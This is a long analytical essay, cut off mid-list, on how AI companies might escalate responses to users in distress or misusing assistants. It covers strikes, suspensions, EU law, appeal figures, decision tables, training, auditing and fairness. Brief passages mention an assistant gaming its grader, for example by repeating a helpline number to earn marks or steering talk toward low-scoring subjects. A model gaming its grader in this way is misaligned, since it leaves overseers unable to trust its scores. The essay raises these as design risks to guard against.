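YouTube keeps a strike on record for longer than the restriction it triggers. A first strike stops the user from posting for a week, and a second within 90 days stops them for two weeks. Full privileges then return automatically, but each strike stays on the channel for 90 days, and YouTube may remove the channel after three strikes in the same 90 days. An AI company could likewise restore ordinary access quickly while keeping a record of what happened.

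A fixed expiry date is easy to understand but also easy to exploit. Someone who earns a strike every 46 days never has three within 90 days, so they could collect about eight a year without reaching the limit. YouTube deals with this by keeping the power to close a channel for repeated violations even if it is below the limit. A score that fades gradually is harder to exploit, but users would struggle to work out when their accounts would return to normal.

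For ordinary misuse, publishing an expiry date is worth the risk that a few people will time their violations around it. For signs of violence, reviewers also need a record that expires more slowly, to consult when something new happens. An old entry in that record should not trigger a penalty by itself.

For less serious violations, Meta's heavier penalties typically start only at the seventh strike. Bickert defends this partly on the grounds that Meta makes mistakes, such as treating a joke about "kidnapping" a friend for dinner as a threat. That threshold may be reasonable for jokes wrongly flagged as threats, but it would be far too high for a man who keeps asking an AI assistant how to follow his ex-partner home. The number of strikes allowed before a heavier penalty should therefore depend on how serious the conduct is and how certain the company is that it happened.

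Bickert also gives a practical reason for avoiding long penalties. Meta's old system often blocked people from posting for 30 days, which made it harder to spot trends in violations and sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer, because blocked users can't commit the further violations that would get them removed. Similarly, a suspended user of an AI assistant sends no messages for a classifier to analyze.

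When a suspension ends, the company could apply stricter filters for a few weeks and then lift them if nothing further happens. It should tell the user about this plan on the day the suspension starts. Vague phrases such as "few violations" make a system harder to game, but a user under a limit needs to know when it will end or what would end it.

### Whether Article 23 applies to AI assistants

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to suspend users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content". The platform must warn them first and may suspend them only for "a reasonable period of time". It must also consider the number of illegal items, their share of everything the user posted, their gravity and, where possible, the user's intention. Considering the share protects heavy users, who would otherwise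 collect more strikes because they post more.

Article 23 probably does not cover a private conversation with an AI assistant. It applies to online platforms, which store and publicly distribute what users provide. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms and ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Article 23 therefore applies to suspensions on Roblox, but ChatGPT's designation as a search engine doesn't extend the article to suspensions on ChatGPT.

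Platform law generally protects companies from liability for content that their users upload. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that classifying a chatbot as a platform would have implied that its answers were somebody else's content. There is a stronger case for applying Article 23 to the parts of ChatGPT that do resemble a platform, such as the store where users publish customized versions of it.

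Other parts of the law may apply indirectly to ordinary conversations. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and related systems. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a related system, and they include mental well-being among the risks to assess. Such an assessment could examine what happens to users after a suspension, which Article 23 does not require even platforms to do.

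Article 23 is still a useful model for minor misuse, because it requires repeated misuse and a warning before suspension and limits how long the suspension lasts. It fits the other cases badly, because talking about suicide isn't illegal content, and a company shouldn't have to wait for a second request before suspending someone who has asked for help with a shooting.

### What appeal figures can't show

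Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025. It received 35,000 appeals in that period, equal to about 5% of the number of bans. Fewer than 3% of appeals succeeded, overturning 1,000 bans.

These figures can't show how many bans were mistaken, because error rates ten times apart could produce the published total of overturned bans. If 2% of bans (13,800 accounts) were mistaken, a tenth of those users appealed, and reviewers recognized 70% of the mistakes, Anthropic would have overturned 966 bans. It would also have overturned 966 if only 0.2% were mistaken, every one of those users appealed, and reviewers were equally good at recognizing mistakes.

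A person whom Anthropic bans by mistake may switch to another assistant instead of appealing, while a spammer with hundreds of accounts has little reason to appeal. The total also combines bans made on different grounds, so an account opened in an unsupported country counts the same as one closed over a threat of violence. Finding the error rate would require a second review of randomly chosen bans, including those that nobody appealed.

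Restoring a suspended account can also be a mistake, whether the company does so on appeal or on its own initiative. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him produce false clinical reports that he sent to her family and colleagues. According to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), she alleges that OpenAI's software deactivated his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that a reviewer judged this a mistake and restored the account the next day, although the chat logs named people he was targeting.

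OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. The woman says she had sent the company a notice of abuse before then. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May. If she is right, the reviewer may have correctly rejected the weapons label but missed a different danger in the same messages. Before restoring an account, a reviewer should therefore check whether the original flag was correct and whether anything else in the history justifies a limit.

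Appeals can also be slow. Anthropic has warned users that replies are taking longer than usual. If a suspension lasts three days and the appeal takes a week, a successful appeal comes too late to restore any access. It can still remove the strike, so the mistake doesn't count towards a heavier penalty later.

### Suspending a user in distress

OpenAI's rules could leave a frightened user unsure whether admitting to self-harm puts her account at risk. An OpenAI help page online in June 2026 listed "Violence and self-harm" among the grounds for deactivation. However, OpenAI said in its April statement that ChatGPT responds to distress by offering crisis resources and encouraging the user to seek help, and it says on a newer help page that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to account closure. The listed ground may be meant for people who encourage others to harm themselves.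 Meta's term for this kind of violation, "suicide promotion", is much clearer.

Suppose a woman has told an assistant on most nights for a month that she wants to die, and the company suspends her for a week. She loses the one place where she has been talking about it, along with any safety plan she wrote there. The company can no longer monitor her risk, because its software has no messages to score, and a trusted contact who relies on the software's alerts will not get one. At the end of the week her record will show seven days without a flag, which could be mistaken for improvement.

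The best argument for suspending an at-risk user is that the assistant may be making her worse, by feeding a delusion or giving her details about methods that it should have withheld. But in that case the assistant is at fault, so the company should restrict the assistant first. It could switch models, stop using earlier conversations that reinforce the delusion, or block certain subjects while still answering anything she writes about her safety. If none of that works, suspending her may be the least harmful choice left. Someone should reach her before her access ends, and the company should record the suspension as a product failure, not as a strike against her.

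OpenAI's October rule concerns violence and harm to other people, not suicide, but it could still catch people whose distress takes the form of violent thoughts. A new mother may have unwanted images of hurting her baby, a recognized symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder, and write about them every night because they horrify her. A classifier could flag this as a fixation on seriously harming another person. If ChatGPT ended several of her conversations and OpenAI then paused her account, she might take it as proof that she was dangerous. Before any pause, a reviewer should read her messages to see whether she wants to do what she describes or dreads it.

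Some users in distress threaten other people, as the man in the stalking lawsuit allegedly did. When a user is using the assistant to harass someone, protecting the victim can justify locking the account, even if the user is ill. The company then needs another way to have the danger monitored, such as referring the case to the police or a threat assessment specialist.

A locked account can keep some functions. Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal, delete their account and, with some restrictions, export their data. The page they see after logging in could also show a crisis line and let them reread a safety plan. For someone who might be in danger, the company could leave open a limited version of the assistant that discusses only immediate safety and how to reach help.

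## Writing the policy down and training a model to follow it

Someone has to write down when each escalation step begins, what it allows and when it ends, because a company can't train or audit a model against a general instruction to be more careful. The company can then train the model to follow these rules, program the surrounding software to apply them, or combine the two.

### The form of a decision rule

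An escalation policy can copy the form of a *just-in-time adaptive intervention*, a health programme, usually on a phone, that changes its support as a person's state changes. An app for people giving up smoking might send a coping exercise when the user reports a craving and send nothing while she is asleep. The behavioural scientist Inbal Nahum-Shani and colleagues describe such programmes in terms of decision points (the moments when the software chooses what to do), the variables used to make the choice, the available options, and the rule that uses those variables to select an option at each decision point.

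For an assistant, the decision points could be each new message, the start of a new conversation and the end of a human review. The variables could include the estimated risk, whether the user has mentioned a plan, and how they responded to the last step. One rule might be that after each message, the assistant asks about suicide if the estimated risk is 10% or more and it hasn't already asked that day.

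Writing out each part of the policy separately makes it easy to spot a missing one. In the Raines' account of ChatGPT, for example, the rule was missing.

Existing rules in health apps tend to be simple. Guan et al. (2026) reviewed 61 health-app interventions for adolescents and young adults. The rules were typically symptom thresholds, and the software commonly applied them once a day or after a particular event. An assistant may get a new message every few seconds, which gives it many more chances to respond in time but also to change course for no good reason.

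### A small policy for distress

The policy below is an invented example for distress only. "Estimate" means the estimated probability that the user is in a crisis now.

| Step | Starts when | What happens | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | This is the default | Normal answers | A trigger below applies |
| Attentive | The estimate reaches 2% | The assistant reads new messages in light of earlier ones, asks about unclear remarks and offers crisis information once | The estimate falls below 1% |
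| Safety first | The estimate reaches 10%, or the user says she is thinking about suicide | The assistant asks about a plan and means, withholds details that have become risky, offers a counsellor and helps write a safety plan | The estimate falls below 5% and she has answered a question about her safety, or two weeks pass without a new signal |
| Human review | The estimate reaches 23%, or she describes a plan and has the means, or two attempts at the previous step change nothing | A reviewer reads the history within an hour and may alert a trusted contact. The assistant tells her this and keeps talking | The reviewer chooses a milder step. After that, only a new signal reopens the case |

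A user can start at any step, so a serious first message goes straight to human review. At every step, the assistant refuses to supply a method, and nothing the user says about her own distress counts as a strike.

Each exit threshold is lower than the matching entry threshold. Suppose a user's risk estimate runs 9%, 11%, 9%, 12% and 8% over five messages. With a single threshold of 10%, she would move up, down, up and down again. The assistant would ask whether she had a plan, go back to brisk help with her essay, and then ask again. If her estimate has to fall below 5% before she moves down, she moves up once and stays there. Engineers call this *hysteresis*. A thermostat works the same way when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

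The gap should be wider than the ordinary variation in the estimate, which a company could measure by scoring many conversations several times with small changes in wording. For the same reason, NHS Talking Therapies ignores changes of less than 6 points on its depression questionnaire.

A wider gap keeps people at the stricter step for longer. In the earlier example of a decaying score, a single flag put the estimate at 11%, which took five days to fall below 2% and eight to fall below 1%. Those three extra days would do an innocent user almost no harm if the step were closer attention, but much more if it were suspension, so this method suits mild steps best.

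The company may have good reason to stay in the "safety first" step when the estimate is 7%, even though the threshold rule supports that step only above 10%. The rule is for deciding whether to act when a user is starting fresh. A user who has just been asked about suicide has already borne most of the awkwardness, and dropping the subject too early has its own risks.

### One user, three conversations

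In an invented example, a student named Nadia asks the assistant on Monday night to help her write an email withdrawing from a course, and adds that it won't matter soon anyway. The assistant asks what she means. She says she is exhausted and going home for a while.

On Wednesday Nadia opens a new chat and asks how many of her sleeping tablets would be dangerous. The assistant doesn't give a number. It asks whether she is thinking of killing herself. She says she thinks about it most nights and the tablets are in her desk, but she has no plan for tonight. The assistant tells her that a person at the company will read the conversation, and suggests that she ring her sister, her trusted contact. Her sister comes over and takes the tablets away. The reviewer sees this, decides that no alert is needed, and moves Nadia down to "safety first".

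On Saturday she returns for help with an essay. She mentions that she has seen a doctor and that her sister still has the tablets. Later she writes that she still feels like a burden.

The table uses the method from the earlier section on repeated signals, with a base rate of 0.15% and a daily d of 0.9. The likelihood ratios are guesses, each meant to account for what Nadia had already said.

| Moment | Likelihood ratio | Estimate | Step |
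|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, "it won't matter soon" | 20 | 2.9% | Attentive |
| Monday, her explanation | 0.7 | 2.1% | Attentive |
| Wednesday, the question about tablets | 15 | 16% | Safety first |
| Wednesday, her answer | 10 | 66% | Human review |
| Saturday, before she writes anything | none | 22% | Safety first |
| Saturday, the news about her sister and the doctor | 0.25 | 6% | Safety first |
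| Saturday, "a burden" | 2 | 12% | Safety first |

If the company had kept no record of Monday, the estimate after Wednesday's question would have been 2.2% instead of 16%, and many people ask that question because they are worried about an accident. On Thursday the estimate was still 48%, so without the rule about reopening cases, the software would have sent her straight back to the reviewer who had just dealt with her. On Saturday, a single threshold of 10% would have moved her down and back up within one conversation.

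If nothing else happens, Nadia moves down to "attentive" on Tuesday and returns to ordinary treatment the following Monday, two weeks after the first conversation.

A policy that lets the assistant ask people directly can still work when the guesses behind its score are poorly calibrated. If the question about tablets had a likelihood ratio of 5, the estimate would have reached only 6% and Nadia would have stayed at "attentive". But the assistant can also ask about an unclear remark at that step, and her answer would still have raised the estimate to 39% and sent the case to a reviewer.

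### Fixed rules and judgement

Some parts of this policy should be fixed rules. One is the refusal to supply methods, because a single lapse can kill someone and because a user who keeps pushing can eventually get an exception if the rule allows any. The triggers for human review, the list of people who may contact a relative, and the time limits should also be fixed, because users need to know them before they confide anything and auditors need to be able to check them.

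The model has to judge what a remark means, because no rule could list every way of hinting at suicide or distinguish Nadia's question from the same question asked by a mother with a toddler. The model should also decide how to word its own question and whether to ask it now or after one more message.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar distinction in the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. Hard rules apply whatever a user or developer asks for, while defaults can be changed. For grey areas, OpenAI adds rubrics that list considerations for the model to weigh. The company argues that specific guidance is useful even for a very capable model, because the model rarely knows the user's full situation and would otherwise treat similar requests differently.

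Whether an escalation policy works can depend on where its rules sit in such a hierarchy. In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced, the ban on encouraging self-harm and the instruction to advise immediate help for a user in imminent danger were hard rules. But most of the guidance on supportive conversation, including the instruction never to "change or quit the conversation", was a default that a user could override. Under those rules, a man could probably have made ChatGPT stop asking how he was feeling by telling it to. If users can turn off safety questions with one sentence, those questions will be missing from many of the conversations that need them. A better rule would let users limit how often the assistant asks but still allow it to ask after a new sign of risk.

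The model could also have more freedom to move a user up than down. If it detects alarming signs that the score doesn't reflect, it should be able to act as if the user were one step higher or send the case to a reviewer. If it assesses a high score as mistaken, it should flag this in a note to the reviewer and stay at the current step. This would make false alarms last longer, which is tolerable while the steps are mild. If a reviewer notes that a user writes thrillers, for example, that note should override the score.

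### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants its models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). As the commentator Mowshowitz summarizes it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should adjust to a user's history, silently or naturally where possible, without generalizing too far from it, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information.

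A model can reasonably use the fact that someone is vegetarian without mentioning that it remembers. But when it refuses a request because of earlier signs of risk, it should say so, since the user can't correct a misunderstanding she doesn't know about. In Nadia's case, the assistant should mention Monday's remark when it declines to give a number.

Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Spec is a constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. *Claude’s Constitution* is written primarily for Claude, whereas the Spec is mainly for people, including employees, users and policymakers. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that it explains its intentions and reasons thoroughly, and that the constitution directly shapes the model's behaviour. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened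 the difference.

An escalation policy needs both specific rules and the reasons behind them. Reasons help with cases that nobody listed. If a model understands that the aim is to avoid leaving someone alone at the worst moment, it has some basis for handling a user who writes in a private code. Rules make the policy easier to audit, because an auditor can check whether a reviewer saw a case within an hour but not whether the model had the right character.

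Both companies have some specific rules for vulnerable users. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for under-18s that call for extra care with subjects such as self-harm, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Anthropic's limits on when Claude may end a conversation also protect users at imminent risk, and are among the few published rules that depend on repetition.

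The 2025 Model Spec gave more guidance on what a user reveals than on how often they reveal it. It told the model to respond supportively when context "strongly suggests a credible risk", even if the user never mentioned suicide. In its example, a user writes that he has lost his job and can't pay the rent, then asks where to buy a rope, and the wrong answer directs him to a hardware store.

That example puts the warning sign and the request in the same message. The case would be harder if he had mentioned the job on Monday and asked about rope on Thursday, after a cheerful exchange about camping. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Pairs of conversations that differ only in an earlier message would teach a model more.

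The 2025 version also covered stated intent to harm others. The model could calculate the volume of a spherical bomb as a geometry problem, but had to refuse if the user said he wanted to build one. It was not allowed to ask about his intentions to decide whether to help, presumably because anyone can give an innocent answer. That rule makes sense for misuse but not for distress, where the assistant should ask directly about safety.

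Neither document could serve as a complete escalation policy. OpenAI says its Spec describes the model and not the whole product, so the rules for alerts and account limits have to be elsewhere. Anthropic calls its constitution the final authority and wants its other guidance to be consistent with it. At either company, someone has to make sure the model and the review team use the same escalation triggers.

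### Training on whole conversations

Companies train assistants partly by scoring their replies and adjusting the model to produce more like the high-scoring ones. This can't teach escalation if the grader sees only one reply at a time. The grader might give full marks to each of a hundred helpline referrals, even though the assistant should have responded differently by the hundredth.

The training examples therefore need several turns, with the correct last reply depending on an earlier turn. One example could end with Nadia's question about tablets after her remark on Monday, and the assistant should withhold the number and ask about suicide. Another could end with the same question after a conversation about making a flat safe for a visiting toddler, and the assistant should give ordinary safety advice. A model that reacts only to the word "tablets" will get one of them wrong.

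Matched harmless conversations are also necessary because dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose half the training conversations involve a user at risk. A cue with a likelihood ratio of 15 then implies a 94% probability of risk. Among ChatGPT's users, where the base rate is 0.15%, the same cue implies a probability of 2.2%. A model that learned the 94% figure would treat thousands of anxious parents as suicidal. The company can correct this by adding many more harmless conversations or by giving mistakes on them more weight. The harmless set should include difficult cases, such as grieving people, nurses and crime writers, because a model can respond correctly to questions about recipes and spreadsheets without learning restraint.

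A fixed transcript can't show how a user would respond to a new question from the assistant, so some training would need simulated users, played by a second model. The grader could be given facts about the simulated user that the assistant doesn't know, such as whether she has the tablets and whether she would lie if the assistant mentioned calling her parents. Simulated users may be too cooperative, because language models tend to explain themselves in full sentences. If simulated users with suicidal thoughts always admit to them when asked, the assistant will learn to trust a "no" too much.

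The grader would then score the whole conversation. It could check whether the assistant noticed the danger, escalated at the right message, kept inviting the user to talk, and returned to normal when the danger passed. It should deduct marks for giving the same helpline number five times, or the assistant will learn that repeating it is a safe way to earn marks. A single score for forty messages doesn't identify which reply went wrong, so combining it with scores for individual replies would help.

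Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes some of these pieces already in use. The company's tests include long conversations and ambiguous contexts. Claude models grade the replies, and people check the grades. When testing reveals a problem, the company can update its reward models, which score replies during training. It also uses advice from ThroughLine, a crisis support organization, so that Claude doesn't simply refuse to discuss self-harm.

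OpenAI's approach to partial answers, called *safe completion*, trains ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe parts of a request and respond cautiously to the rest where it can do so safely. A grader for this kind of training has to judge what the reply discloses, rather than whether the request sounded alarming. In reply to Nadia, a safe completion would leave out the dangerous number, but could tell her to ring poison control at once if she had already taken too many.

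This suits an escalation policy because the assistant can withhold more as the risk rises without cutting the user off. But several safe replies can add up to an unsafe one, which is another reason to grade the whole exchange. For example, a user could ask about the strength of a tablet on Monday, body weight on Tuesday and interactions with alcohol on Wednesday.

OpenAI acknowledges that no training process covers every situation, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For instance, a model might learn that danger always comes in the last third of a long conversation, because the people who wrote the training examples built up to it.

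### OpenAI's reported gains

In May 2026 OpenAI reported how much its work on context had improved ChatGPT's responses. This work included new policies, training and safety summaries. OpenAI tested ChatGPT on difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response.

| Setting | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
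| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model at the time. These are large gains on the problem that matters most for an escalation policy, recognizing that an earlier message has changed the meaning of a later one, but they are hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't publish the before-and-after rates.

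Because the baselines are missing, the improvements can be read in at least three ways. OpenAI had given a baseline for a different test in October 2025. heise's *ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5 had responded as desired in 27% of conversations showing signs of psychosis or mania, and that an update raised this to 92%. That result could be described as a 241% improvement, a gain of 65 percentage points or an 89% fall in failures.

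If the 50% figure is a relative increase in safe responses, the old rate was at most 67%, because one and a half times anything higher would exceed 100%. If it means 50 percentage points, the old rate was at most 50%. On either reading, the earlier system failed at least a third of these self-harm tests. If it instead means that failures halved, the old rate could have been anything. This last reading is possible because OpenAI described some of its October results as reductions in unsatisfactory responses, but it fits the wording of the May announcement less well.

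The 16% figure is ambiguous for the same reason. The model may have learned little about threats to others in a single conversation, or it may already have been good at recognizing them and had little room to improve.

OpenAI also gave no false-alarm rate. In ordinary conversations, it found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without safety summaries. That is reassuring about everyday use, but an average preference would hardly change if overreaction spoiled one ordinary chat in 500. Overreaction is most likely to harm people whose harmless conversations resemble dangerous ones, so the useful figure for them is the share of such conversations in which the model wrongly became more cautious.

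The announcement doesn't separate the effects of the training from those of the summaries either. A company deciding whether to keep notes about people's distress would want to know how much of the improvement it could get from the training alone.

### Telling the model the score

A company can also change a model's replies without retraining it. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving models a running measure of how delusional a user's language was.

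They trained a classifier on Reddit posts to score any message from 0 to 1. They then had GPT-5-nano imitate 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in communities about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices, using five sample posts from each person. These simulated users talked with GPT-5 and two small open models, Llama-8B and Qwen-8B, in conversations of 34 turns each.

Without the score in the prompt, the score for delusional language in users' messages rose by about 0.02 a turn with all three models. When the researchers added the score of the user's latest message to the prompt and told the model to respond "accordingly", the score fell by 0.017 to 0.019 a turn.

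In one example, a user believes that a website's moderators are secretly talking about him. The model without the score called this alarming and asked what other patterns suggested they were watching him. With the score, it replied that it couldn't confirm what the moderators intended, and offered to explain how moderation works or help him appeal.

That is a striking change for one added line, but the experiment doesn't show that the number was responsible, because the researchers only compared prompts that included a score with prompts that didn't. Mentioning a "delusion score" may make a model more cautious whatever the number is, and a fixed warning might have worked as well. They also gave the score only in conversations with users from the delusion-related communities, so the study can't show whether it would make a model suspicious of someone asking about an ordinary topic such as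 cooking.

The same classifier supplied the score and measured the outcome, so a model could do well by steering the conversation towards subjects that score low. Two people read 100 of the conversations, and their judgement of whether delusional language was falling matched the experimental condition 88% of the time, which is some reassurance. The users were language models, and each one's language resembled its own source more closely than a random person's. But language models tend to follow the tone of a conversation, whereas a man who really believes that the moderators are after him might hold that belief more firmly, or decide that the assistant is working for them. Shimgekar and colleagues describe the conversations as controlled stress tests and make no clinical claims.

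Run-time instructions still have practical advantages. A company can change them the day it finds a mistake, and can log exactly what information the model had when it replied. Anthropic already does something similar for misuse. If a classifier detects a possible attempt to create spam or malware, software can add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing text that guides its replies.

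For the example policy, software could maintain the risk estimate and tell the model which step applies and what that step permits. The model would not have to work out what "accordingly" means for a score of 0.16, and training could focus on carrying out each step well. The model would still need to read the conversation, since a classifier that misses a private code will report no risk. An experiment could give the same model the raw score, the named step, a fixed warning or nothing, and test each version on dangerous conversations and on harmless ones that closely resemble them.

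## Checking whether the policy works

An audit has to check whether the company followed its escalation policy, whether it applied the policy evenly, and whether people fared better as a result. Compliance alone is not enough, because a company can follow a bad policy exactly and still do harm. Even a good policy can fail if the software applies it twice as often to harmless users who write in slang as to other harmless users. Auditors can check compliance with staged conversations and logs, and evenness by comparing groups of users. Finding out whether people fared better usually takes an experiment.

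### Advice that comes too early or too late

Nobody can ethically put real people into a crisis to see how an assistant responds, so these tests use simulated users. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) based their simulated users on chat histories donated by 22 people. They varied each user's tone and knowledge of health to make 1,584 versions, then ran 14,256 simulations with them, each 60 sessions long. In two-thirds of the simulations, a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety occurred halfway through. In half of those, the user brought up the crisis again later.

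The CARE framework measures whether advice suits the user's stage of recovery. Advice is *premature* if the user isn't ready for it, such as recommending long-term therapy to someone in the middle of a panic attack. It is *lagging* if the assistant is still offering breathing exercises when the user is ready to plan. Advice the user asked for and safety-critical referrals don't count as premature. The premature rate is a share of all advice, while the lagging rate covers only advice to users who are ready for next steps, so the two can't be added together.

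In CARE, a user moves to the next stage of recovery only after two separate messages show progress, but a new crisis sends her back to the first stage at once. The example policy for distress also makes it easier to escalate than to de-escalate.

After a crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches of the same simulations. Premature advice was almost twice as common when the user's recovery had stalled as when it was going steadily. A stronger response doesn't have to be a longer-term one, so this finding can be consistent with stepped care, which calls for something stronger when a patient isn't improving. For example, a user whose recovery has stalled may need a counsellor tonight, before any advice about finding a therapist.

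The assistant's omissions were a bigger problem. In simulations where the user never returned to the crisis, it left out support that clinicians expected in 59% of sessions about suicidal thoughts and 83% of those about anxiety. When the user did return to it, the figures were 31% and 67%. Most often, the assistant failed to follow up or help plan next steps. Only about 2% of sessions contained something unproductive by the standards of the clinicians' guide, so a test that counted only harmful replies would have given the assistant a nearly perfect score. Still, Min and colleagues don't recommend following up every time, because some users won't want a reminder.

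The assistant was Gemma 4-31B, an open model from Google, with a memory system the researchers built to resemble those of consumer chatbots, so the results don't describe ChatGPT or Claude. Language models labelled the advice, and the study did not measure anyone's wellbeing.

### Four patterns of risk

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as getting permission for something risky. A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 10 for how concerning it was. The conversations fell into four patterns:

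| Pattern | What happened to the scores | What an auditor might check |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | They hardly rose | Whether the chatbot was overcautious with harmless users |
| Gradual escalation | They rose over many exchanges | Whether the policy considers the conversation as a whole |
| Early escalation | They rose after the first exchange and stayed high | Whether the chatbot recognized the danger at all |
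| Recovery | They rose and then fell | Whether the right response came too late |

The last column is an interpretation, but it shows why an average score is a poor guide to what needs fixing. Timing also mattered in a follow-up experiment. The researchers replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer one and let the conversation continue. For at least five exchanges, the chatbot's replies were less concerning than those in an unchanged copy of the conversation.

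The researchers instructed the simulated users to provoke failures, so some of the rise in risk reflects the users' persistence. All nine models are more than a year old, and the researchers tested them through developer interfaces, which lack the consumer products' memory and safety software.

### How far to trust an automated judge

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked an automated judge against clinicians. The researchers all work at Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test, VERA-MH. Clinicians from the company rated 90 simulated conversations on five points, including whether the chatbot asked directly about safety and guided the user to human care.

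The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A GPT-4o judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. But the four models tried as judges caught only 77% to 85% of the clinicians' ratings of high potential for harm. Agreement with the clinicians was also better when the user was open about suicidal thoughts and in imminent danger, which are the easier cases. The simulated users were also poor at hiding things, and how much they disclosed matched their instructions in only 36.5% of the clinicians' ratings.

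A test needs more conversations if the judge misses some failures. In the earlier example about whether to continue a conversation, the rate at which an assistant supplied a suicide method had to be below 1 in 200 conversations. With a perfect judge, about 600 test conversations with no failures would give 95% confidence that the true rate was below that limit. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the test needs about 750.

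None of these three studies tests a complete escalation policy, because they examine only what the model writes. A company could test the whole policy using accounts with scripted histories. One account could repeat Nadia's week, and the auditor would check that the case reached a reviewer on Wednesday and that the account later returned to ordinary treatment. In a matching account, a toddler's parent could ask the same question about tablets. Reviewers shouldn't know which accounts are tests, but someone must intercept any alert before it reaches a real relative or the police.

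The company should also check its logs to see, for instance, how often a reviewer read an urgent case within the promised hour. That check misses every case the software failed to recognize, so an auditor also needs to review a random sample of unflagged conversations.

### Comparing groups of users

The CARE study includes a simple fairness test, in which the same simulated people went through the same crises in different tones. Users who sounded upset received advice in 65% of the assistant's replies, compared with 69% to 73% for the other tones. But slightly less of the advice they received was premature (16.3%, compared with 19.0% for verbose users). An auditor has to check whether such differences suit what people need, because different treatment isn't necessarily unfair.

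A company can test languages and dialects in the same way. Native speakers should rewrite each conversation as they would say it, because a literal translation can turn a joke into a threat or lose a hint about suicide. The auditor then compares the escalation step each version reaches. The set should include harmless phrases that sound alarming, such as "I'm dead" from a teenager reacting to something funny.

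With real users, the auditor should compare two error rates across groups: the *false-alarm rate*, the share of people not at risk whom the software flags, and the *miss rate*, the share of people at risk whom it doesn't. The share of flags that are correct can mislead, because it also depends on how common risk is in each group. Suppose the detector from the earlier example flags 80% of people at risk and 1% of everyone else in each of two language groups. If 0.15% of the first group and 0.6% of the second are at risk, 11% of flags are correct in the first group and 33% in the second, even though the error rates are the same.

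Small differences in error rates between groups can also grow from one step to the next. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1% of users who write in one dialect and 2% of those who write in another. If a stronger step requires two independent flags, 1 in 10,000 users of the first dialect will reach it wrongly, compared with 4 in 10,000 of the second, so the gap grows from twofold to fourfold. If the dialect causes the errors, the second flag will often repeat the first mistake, and even more people will reach the stronger step by error. An auditor should therefore compare the groups at every step.

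The auditor needs about 2,300 people who are not at risk in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 1% and 2%. Misses are harder to measure because people at risk are rare. Telling a 20% miss rate from a 30% one takes about 290 people at risk in each group. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, finding them by reading random users' conversations would mean checking about 193,000 users per group. The auditor can read fewer conversations by selecting more of those that contain weak warning signs, along with some that contain none, and then weighting the results to represent everyone.

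The people who decide which cases are real should speak the user's language and shouldn't see the software's score. Equal error rates can still cause unequal harm because a police visit is more dangerous for some minority groups, so a company may need a lower false-alarm rate for those groups at the step where police are sent.

Appeals can reveal a particular mistake, such as a filter mistaking a slang word for a threat, but they are a poor way to compare groups. If speakers of one language appeal half as often because the form is in English, the policy will appear to make half as many mistakes about them. Appeals also reveal little about errors in responding to distress, since a user who is asked about suicide unnecessarily has no penalty to appeal.

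### A trial that randomizes people twice

Researchers have to compare a policy with an alternative to learn whether it helps. A *sequential multiple assignment randomized trial*, or SMART, suits stepped policies because it tests more than one decision. The researchers first randomly assign people to one of two responses. After a set time, they randomly assign those who haven't improved to one of two next steps.

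An ordinary trial of two complete policies could show which worked better, but not easily which step made the difference. A SMART can also detect a first step whose benefit appears later. For example, a gentle question might do little on the first night but make the user more willing to talk to a counsellor on the second.

A trial of an escalation policy could work like this:

1. Adults agree to take part while they are well, perhaps when they name a trusted contact. They enter the trial if they later reach the "safety first" step.
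2. The assistant either helps the user write a safety plan or offers a live chat with a counsellor, chosen at random.
3. A day later, the researchers count a user as not responding if her estimated risk is still 5% or more, or if she hasn't answered a question about her safety.
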